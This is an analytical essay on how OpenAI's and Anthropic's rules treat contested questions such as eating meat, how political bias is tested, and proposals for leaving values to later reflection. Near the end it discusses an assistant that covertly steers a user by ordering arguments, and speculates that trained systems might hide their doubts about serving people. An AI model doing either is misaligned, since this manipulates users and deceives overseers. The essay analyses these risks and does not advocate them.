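A benchmark can reward a model for detecting disagreement among people, but developers also have to decide how the model should answer. They can write a rule, such as "present the main views and don't take a side", and judge whether replies follow it, even if the question has no correct conclusion. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model, Claude. Developers can also train models on such rules, for instance by turning them into rubric criteria.

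### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives different instructions for different kinds of question.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support |
| Personal taste | What do you think of anchovy ice cream? | Chat, and respect the user's taste |
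| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance |
| About violations of fundamental human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |

OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" on questions with no moral ambiguity. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes. Most of these rules are defaults. A developer can have the model argue against affirmative action, and a user can ask it to argue for almost any position. The defaults therefore resemble Sorensen and colleagues' target of giving the range of reasonable answers, while the exceptions resemble steering the model to a viewpoint.

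In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side. The model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin and gives the result. RLHF and debate can also produce arbitrary answers, but with these methods the user has no way of knowing that the answer is arbitrary.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar". Under the new version, the model should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user asks about meat, the model can raise considerations the user may have missed, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made.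 Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. Benchmarks that leave out disputed questions have the same weakness.

Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, listed principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). Its replacement, from January 2026, relies more on judgment. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who all serve people with opposing views. On questions such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. If a user asks for one, Claude can decline while admitting that it has a view. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025,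 the model instead replies that it has no opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state the facts plainly, even if they are unwelcome to some.

The companies also differ in how much they write about the nature of ethics. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want to adjudicate morality at a broad level. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", which requires some idea of what "good" means, but its constitution leaves that meaning open. Anthropic uses moral words in their ordinary sense and allows that ethics may depend on culture, express attitudes or be indeterminate. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude, like people, can act ethically without first resolving these questions.

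### The question about meat

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is a moral question, so the model should take no stance. A good reply would describe what is known about farm animals' lives and then set out the main moral views. Anthropic's constitution leads to much the same reply, because the disagreement is mainly about values. A reply that simply called eating meat wrong would break both rules, and a tester could see this without knowing whether eating meat is wrong.

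However, the rule replaces the original question with two others: whether it is contested, and what counts as treating the sides fairly. These don't always have determinate answers either.

As worded, OpenAI's exception for "fundamental human rights violations" covers slavery but not the treatment of animals. Someone who thinks factory farming is as wrong as slavery would object that OpenAI has decided part of the question by leaving animals out. In 1850, many educated Americans defended slavery, so a model following a rule based only on whether informed people disagree would have presented both sides. The exception prevents this only for wrongs that people already recognise, a limitation that should worry moral realists most.

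Under OpenAI's standard of fairness, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can call for different proportions. Suppose, as before, that 80% of a country's adults think eating meat is acceptable. Going by acceptance alone, a 300-word reply would use 240 words to defend eating meat and 60 to criticise it, and the split would vary by country. But a survey is not evidence about how much animals' interests matter, so someone going by evidence might divide the space equally. OpenAI's example about raising taxes on the wealthy gives each side a paragraph of about the same length and mentions no polls.

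### A public dispute that evidence settles

The question "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" also divides the public, but it has a determinate answer. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children, published in 2019, found no increase in autism among those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and other large studies have found the same. Under both companies' rules, the model should therefore answer with a plain "no". If a user instead asks why vaccines cause autism, the model has to deal with a false premise. OpenAI clarified its guidance on false and unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

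Deciding which sources to trust can still be difficult. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. A model that deferred to government health agencies would have had to change its answer, even though the studies had not changed. The model or its trainers therefore have to assess the research directly.

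Whether schools should require vaccination is a contested question, as with masks. A good reply would state the medical facts without hedging and present several views only on the requirement. A single rule for the whole topic would mishandle either the facts or the requirement.

### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias, and looked for five faults:

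- dismissing or belittling the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political tone
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other when several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. The remaining bias appeared mainly in replies to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If 1% of replies were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

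The grader judged replies by standards taken from the Model Spec, so a low score means a model follows OpenAI's idea of neutrality, and other developers could reasonably use a different one. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias.

Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as essays in favor of the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, counting a pair as even-handed if both replies engaged with the request and matched in depth, evidence and helpfulness. It separately recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

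| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. These models are all more than a year old, but the results still show that how models compare depends heavily on the definition of fairness. The two Claude models are almost equally even-handed by the main measure, yet Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views far more often. That difference would matter only to someone who thinks a persuasive essay should mention counterarguments.

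Two graders with the same task can apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. When the researchers read the replies, they found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed even though one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked. Whether such a reply is fair is itself underspecified, because a user who wants an essay would judge it differently from a reader who wants neutral information.

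### What users perceive

Independent research found more bias than these scores suggest. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a 2025 study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which about 10,000 Americans rated replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, users thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans noticed the slant, though Republicans saw more of it. A small change to the prompt made many models' replies more neutral, and users trusted those replies more.

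This doesn't directly contradict the developers' results. Hall's team tested models released before GPT-5, and a model that writes equally good essays for both parties on request may still lean left when someone asks an open question. The study also measured perceived slant, which is different from inaccuracy. If readers think "vaccines do not cause autism" sounds left-wing, a developer could reduce the perceived slant by making the reply vaguer, but that would make it less accurate. The meat question has no agreed answer, so readers' impressions are a more useful guide to whether each side was presented fairly.

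### Standards that people negotiate

A written rule still needs a justification, since the company that writes it has values of its own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two coauthors argue that the justification should be agreement among the people affected. They first criticise the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, and that a single utility score cannot represent incommensurable values. They also deny that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, and argue that expected utility theory cannot show which preferences are morally acceptable. In their view, adding up many people's preferences has all the same problems.

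They propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake could negotiate and accept. People already hold professionals to such standards. Readers who disagree about an issue can still agree that a librarian should help them find books on both sides of it. In the same way, a farmer and a vegetarian who disagree about eating meat might both accept an assistant that presents each of their cases accurately.

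The proposal is strongest when each side would rather have a neutral assistant than risk one that argues for its opponents. It is weaker when someone thinks the other side's position is monstrous. An abolitionist, for example, would have objected to a rule requiring equal time for slaveholders. Negotiators may also have unequal power, and their votes could form a cycle, with majorities preferring rule A to B, B to C, and C to A. Animals have a stake in whether people eat meat but cannot negotiate. People could appoint someone to speak for them, but deciding how much weight to give that person's vote would raise much the same dispute.

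Attempts to involve the public have been more modest. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence of what people think but had no authority, because OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept.

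In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers wrote a constitution from the proposals that had support across opinion groups, then trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. This method produces rules that many people can accept, but it leaves out the divisive proposals, which are the ones a model most needs guidance on. The experiment also did not give the public a permanent role. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's 2026 document does not specify who must approve changes to it.

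### Whether neutrality takes a side

Critics object that a neutral rule expresses values too. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's constitution is Western and liberal because it treats the self-determining individual as the main object of moral concern. Someone who believes religious law settles what people may eat could make this objection to the reply about meat, because presenting several views and letting the user choose assumes that the choice is the user's to make. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* also criticizes a 2025 version of the Model Spec, saying it is "naive or disingenuous" to imply that a model can add important context without controversy.

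OpenAI concedes part of this, admitting that its principle may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong. It also treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda. Its defence is that an assistant's role is to help humanity, "not to shape it". The number of users makes this defence stronger. A friend who argues against eating meat influences a few people, who also have other friends. A model that changed the minds of 1% of 100 million users would move a million people in the same direction, and if its view was wrong, there might be few independent voices left to correct it. This is a good reason for caution even if moral realism is true, because a company can be mistaken about moral facts. But the rule still isn't neutral about everything, since it gives more weight to people's independence than to spreading what may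 be the right answer.

Another objection is that treating both sides equally can mislead. If a tester asked for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't, an honest model would give much better evidence in the second. A grader who compared the quality of the evidence would mark the pair as uneven. Testers can leave such topics out, but many political questions are partly factual. In the debate about six-storey buildings, for example, the evidence might strongly favour one side about rents, while people still disagreed about whether lower rents were worth the disruption. A model could then make the two essays equally persuasive only by leaving out good evidence from one or exaggerating weak evidence in the other.

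Testers could reduce this problem by checking the factual claims first and then comparing only how the replies handle the values. For the second step, they could use a standard from Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should be able to state a position in terms that its supporters would recognise and endorse. This standard does not require equal length or equal evidence. Testers could check it in the same way as for debate judges, by asking vegetarians and livestock farmers whether the reply had put their own case fairly. Some of them might reject any account that did not rebut the opposing case.

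## Leaving value questions to later reflection

A neutral reply lets an AI system discuss a contested question without settling it. Several alignment proposals depend on a more ambitious version of this idea, in which the system leaves value questions open until people can settle them with more time, more knowledge and probably help from AI. Nobody would have to decide now whether the meat question has a right answer. But this works only if waiting does little harm and people eventually reach an answer.

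### The answer a person would give after unlimited thought

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, want to train AI systems on people's answers to questions about what is better or worse. They expect many of these answers to be unreliable, because people are biased, lack expert knowledge and cannot think through very large problems. They therefore define the right answer as the one a person would give after someone had helpfully pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

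A developer can use this definition without taking a position on moral realism. Irving and Askell note that philosophers dispute whether anything is objectively good, and add that AI training cannot yet aim at objective goodness. A realist could accept reflective equilibrium as a practical target and still believe that someone could think forever about eating meat and be wrong.

Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from many parts of the brain, with reasoning playing only a limited role. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing people's errors may not reveal a single set of values.

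They also expect people and cultures to still disagree at reflective equilibrium. On their account, an AI system is still aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. If it can't find such an action, it should leave the matter to further human deliberation. They regard inaction as a fallback that may not be best but is "hopefully safe", because it leaves people where they would have been without powerful AI.

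### A chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure for leaving value questions to later reflection. Their method of narrow elicitation cannot show how good a plan is, so they choose between plans by asking only unambiguous questions. For a single user in a predictable world, the procedure works as follows.

1. An AI system considers many plans and predicts the world that each would lead to. These worlds contain people to whom the user could delegate the decision, such as the user tomorrow if the system locks the door and the user tomorrow if it doesn't.
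2. The user compares these people by asking about the next 24 hours. If one version of the user has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the user will probably prefer the first. The favourite is called H₁.
3. H₁ chooses a favourite, H₂, from the same set of possible worlds. Because H₁ doesn't exist yet, the system predicts what H₁ would say.
4. H₂ chooses H₃, and the process continues for a long time.
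5. The system carries out the plan that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Today's user only has to judge whether tomorrow's version of themselves is safe and well. A much later delegate, who has had time to learn and think, decides moral questions such as whether to eat meat. Users can also delegate to someone they consider wiser, or to a machine. The system doesn't need to predict the last delegate's moral views in detail, because almost any future person will want to be alive and have resources. It can protect people and gather resources for them to use once they know what they want.

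Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could add up along the chain. Suppose each delegate chooses a successor one day ahead, and each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the chain permanently in a bad direction. The chance of avoiding this is about 69% over ten years (0.9999³⁶⁵⁰) and about 3% over a century. The danger is smaller if later delegates can undo earlier mistakes.

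Proponents of using a chain of delegates argue that people already live this way. Everyone makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes those choices lead somewhere good. Proponents also argue that if our future selves cannot work out what to do, even with whatever tools they build, there was probably no hope of a solution anyway. This is a good reply to the objection that the chain is riskier than ordinary life, but it does not show that the last delegate's answer would be right, or that a slightly different chain would have produced the same one.

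### Acting only where wishes agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI system work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The system would then act where their wishes agree. The paper introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred should pay attention to what he would ask for if he knew this.

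Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise when a system extrapolates someone's wishes: spread, muddle and distance. Spread means the result is unpredictable, for example if a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Where spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

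Yudkowsky suggests measuring agreement by how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might then outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If strengths added up, each member of the minority would have to care more than six times as much. Like MaxMin-RLHF, this requires someone to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But he changed his mind while writing the essay and reduced these rules to suggestions for a pleasant future society, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' original design.

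Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes what the system should do when wishes conflict. If nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a hostile AI but people would still like different pizza toppings, the system should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. The system could also help someone whose preferences form a cycle, such as preferring onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It could offer all three at once, find out which one the person would enjoy most, or just make sure that none is poisonous. It could also predict what the person would ask for after learning about the cycle. If the answer depended on how someone explained the cycle, the system could go back to one of the other options.

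This treatment is sensible for pizza, where nobody minds if other people choose differently. It suits the question of eating meat less well, because vegetarians who think eating meat is wrong usually think it is wrong for everyone. Arbital suggests that animals would be safe anyway, because few people in a world with superintelligent AI would gain much from harming them, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

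Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in giving strong minorities this much influence, according to a note added in 2023. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if they fail to agree, one person picked at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than having no future. The 1% could demand control of everything in return for not doing harm. In the note, Yudkowsky accepts this as a decisive reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. A different starting point would avoid the problem, but someone has to choose it before any wishes have been combined.

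### Whether waiting is safe

Irving and Askell point out that inaction is not always a safe fallback. If a car's brakes fail, the driver must immediately swerve left or right around an obstacle, and may not know which to choose. But they think a safe fallback usually exists for long-term decisions, since people can delay a potentially catastrophic choice and gather more information.

Many decisions about values fall between these cases. Postponing them leaves the present arrangement in place, which looks neutral only because people are used to it. The councillor from the housing example can postpone her vote on six-storey buildings, but the two-storey limit stays in force while she thinks, which is what one side wanted. A terminally ill mother who asks for help to die cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Farmers will go on raising and slaughtering animals while people reflect on whether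 that is wrong, and if it is, the delay causes a great deal of harm.

There is still a good argument for delay when only one of the choices is irreversible. A council that refuses taller buildings this year can permit them next year, but it can't easily demolish them once they are built. Which choice is easier to reverse often has a determinate answer, even if the choice itself is contested. This reasoning helps less with eating meat, because no later decision could undo the deaths of animals already slaughtered.

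Competition also makes waiting harder. Irving and Askell compare inaction with a world that has no powerful AI, but other people may have powerful systems that don't wait. Christiano and colleagues therefore have their system gather resources in the meantime. They explicitly assume that the system can do this while keeping people relatively safe and happy, and that people are content for AI to follow present moral views on basic matters until they know more. The second assumption takes a side on some contested questions, since a vegetarian may object that "the basics" should include not slaughtering animals.

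### Two orders of the same arguments

Even if waiting is safe, reflection may not lead to one answer. Suppose a woman is deciding how much a pig's suffering matters on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means as much as the same suffering in a human. She starts at 5 and hears two arguments.

- **Dogs:** It would be terrible to raise dogs for slaughter, and pigs suffer as much as dogs do. A pig's suffering should therefore count for about 8.
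- **Wild animals:** If animals' suffering mattered that much, people would have an urgent duty to rescue wild animals from predators, which seems absurd. It should therefore count for about 2.

When she hears an argument whose conclusion is within 4 points of her current view, she accepts the conclusion and adopts it as her new view. If the conclusion is further away, she rejects one of the premises instead.

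| Order of the arguments | After the first | After the second | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, then wild animals | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wild animals, then dogs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If she hears the arguments in the first order, she reaches 8 and then decides that a duty to rescue wild animals isn't absurd after all. If she hears them in the second, she reaches 2 and then decides that raising dogs for slaughter would be less terrible than she had thought. In both cases she has heard the same arguments, her judgments fit her principles, and hearing the arguments again wouldn't change her mind. So there are two answers to what she would say at reflective equilibrium, and she might give up meat at 8 but keep eating it at 2.

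The result depends on how open she is to distant conclusions. If she accepted only those within 2 points, neither argument would move her and she would stay at 5. If she accepted any conclusion within 6 points, she would move to whichever one she heard last, so she would never settle as long as she kept hearing both.

The example shows only that order can matter. Some of her resistance to distant conclusions is probably a bias that ideal reflection would remove. But removing all such resistance would leave a person with nothing to test an argument against. People reach reflective equilibrium by testing arguments against judgments they already hold, and rejecting a premise because its consequences seem wrong is a normal part of that.

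The order in which people receive evidence about a determinate question doesn't affect their conclusion if they follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the diamond is in the vault or stolen. One clue multiplies the odds of theft by four, and another, independent clue halves them. The odds of theft end up at 2 to 1 whichever clue comes first.

An AI system that simulated the woman's reflection would have to choose the order in which she hears the arguments. It could try many orders and report that half lead to 8 and half to 2, which is a determinate fact about her. The delegation scheme would give no reason to prefer either result, since tomorrow's version of her is equally safe and well fed whichever argument she hears first. To guard against manipulation, Christiano and colleagues would compare futures that look equally good in advance and discount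 the outlier, but an even split has no outlier. Someone would still have to decide what to do with the split, as RLHF developers do when their annotators disagree, except that here the disagreement is within one person.

Yudkowsky's approach handles this better because it doesn't require everyone to reach the same endpoint. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that where there are several stable endpoints, the system should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". He is similarly tolerant about the proposal as a whole. Different initial definitions of people's wishes might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he is content with any that gives people a good place to live. Keeping options open is useful guidance for the woman's future, but it doesn't help the system decide what to serve her for dinner.

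### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that people will get the chance to reflect successfully. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. Dai lists five ways in which this might happen:

- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
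- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI.
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulated people.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives, and people reflect for thousands or millions of years.
- AI systems accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually.

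Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each route, given competition between developers, the difficulty of coordination and people's own weaknesses. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination, since there might be a sixth route. Dai replied that a long search that finds only difficult approaches is some evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter suggested that a fairly good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it.

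The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the last route, and wrote in a draft newsletter opinion that he hoped it would "just work". Dai objected that AI systems might corrupt users' values first, either deliberately, for someone who wanted to persuade people of something, or accidentally, while trying to help. A system that accepts correction may have to ask its user about many unfamiliar situations, and the questions could change what the user cares about.

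The woman in the example shows why such corruption is hard to detect. An assistant that aimed to keep her eating meat could do so just by mentioning wild animals before dogs. It would tell her nothing false and leave out neither argument, and she would sincerely endorse the result. If an assistant with no aim happened to choose the same order at random, her view would depend on chance, but most people wouldn't call that corruption. She reaches the same view in both cases, so only the assistant's reason for choosing the order distinguishes them.

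Shah treated deliberate value corruption mainly as a problem of incentives and policy. For accidental corruption, he expected supervisors who cared about philosophy to know about the danger and tell the system to be careful. If some questions might corrupt people, the system could first help them develop a theory of value corruption and ask those questions later. Shah also argued that most of these problems exist without AI, since a dangerous question could corrupt someone who thought of it on their own.

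Dai doubted that caution would be enough, because people can want to avoid a risk without knowing how to. An AI system may also be a poor guide to philosophical reasoning if people have made little progress on it themselves. Companies also have more reason to improve a system's technical skills than its philosophical ones. Shah agreed that these points counted against saying the route would "just work" but still thought it might be the most promising one to work on.

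Shah's reply about dangerous questions is persuasive for a single conversation that can wait. It is less persuasive when assistants talk to millions of people every day, because those people, unlike a person thinking alone, may meet arguments in an order chosen for a purpose. A developer could adopt part of the solution now, without a theory of which conclusion is correct, by having an assistant vary the order of arguments between users and check whether their conclusions change.

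### Whether the problem belongs to oversight

Dai raised the issue again in 2025, in the comments on the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues. The case assumes "good human input", and Dai worried that debates would present judges with questions unlike any they had considered. People deal with such questions by reasoning philosophically, which is slow and can go wrong in ways that are hard to reverse. Dai pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy as a sign that a tradition's conclusions depend on the path its reasoning takes. The example is suggestive, but the two traditions also had different members and interests, so the order in which they encountered arguments may not explain why their conclusions differ.

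Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the safety case, agreed with much of this but was more hopeful. He compared philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a wide range of cases. Dai objected that nobody can formally state where a flawed philosophical theory is reliable. Irving answered that people may have some sense of a theory's limits, as physicists know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested theirs. Debaters who couldn't teach people a better theory might then convince them that the present one doesn't settle a question, and the system would withhold an answer. Irving acknowledged that withholding answers would limit what people could do with AI, and that the approach would fail if they needed the better theory to compete with other AI systems. Dai replied that decision theory, the study of rational choice, is far more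 confusing than the comparison with physics suggests.

Another commenter, Martín Soto, thought the discussion was mixing two problems. Buhl and colleagues thank him for comments on the safety case, and SCAI's profile *Martin Soto* (2025) describes him as a technical adviser at AISI who has published on decision theory. Soto distinguished questions with a ground truth that takes a lot of computation to find from questions with "literally no ground truth", where people have to weigh their intuitions and discover what they want to do. He placed ethics and decision theory in the second kind. The first kind can cause problems for debate, but he expected these to appear sooner on technical topics than in philosophy. He shared the worry that people might choose the wrong kind of moral deliberation and lose most of the value of the future, but called this problem "totally orthogonal" to making debate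 work in the technical sense.

This is a reasonable way to divide research. A method that reliably exposed errors in AI safety research would be valuable even if it could not help with the meat question, and it would be unfair to fault debate for not finding an answer that doesn't exist. The safety case already excludes value judgments from the questions its AI agent may answer.

The division is harder to maintain once people use the system. Someone has to sort the questions, and moral realists would reject Soto's decision to put all of ethics in the second group. A debate about a question in that group would still produce a winner unless the judge allowed a tie or accepted that there was no answer. Soto wants to leave moral deliberation to people, but they would probably use the same AI systems for it. If those systems had learned in training to win over judges, they could influence the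 deliberation even if every factual debate worked perfectly.

Soto also needs to explain how moral deliberation can be "wrong" if there is no ground truth. It might be wrong if people would reject the process once they understood it, as the woman might if she learned that her assistant had chosen the order of arguments to influence her. This standard doesn't require moral facts, so Dai's worry about corruption still applies even if Soto is right about ethics, although "getting philosophy right" would then mean reasoning in a way that people endorse.

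Dai has since argued that alignment training could itself make AI systems worse at philosophy. Metaethics is unsolved, so a philosophically competent system should be uncertain about the nature of values. This uncertainty gives it two reasons to doubt that serving people is right. Moral realism might be true, in which case people may be mistaken about morality. Or the system's real values might be whatever it would accept at its own reflective equilibrium, which may differ from anyone else's. Training that rewards full commitment to human intentions may suppress these doubts. Dai suggests that a system might come to deny that there are moral facts, profess uncertainty without applying it to its own values, or hide its doubts.

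The argument is speculative and assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. One reply was that developers could have one system study philosophy and others follow instructions, though its author was unsure whether this would remove the conflict. If Dai is right, people who postponed the meat question to think about it with AI's help might get biased advice. An assistant that had learned in training to deny moral facts would tell them that the question has no right answer, whether or not that is true.
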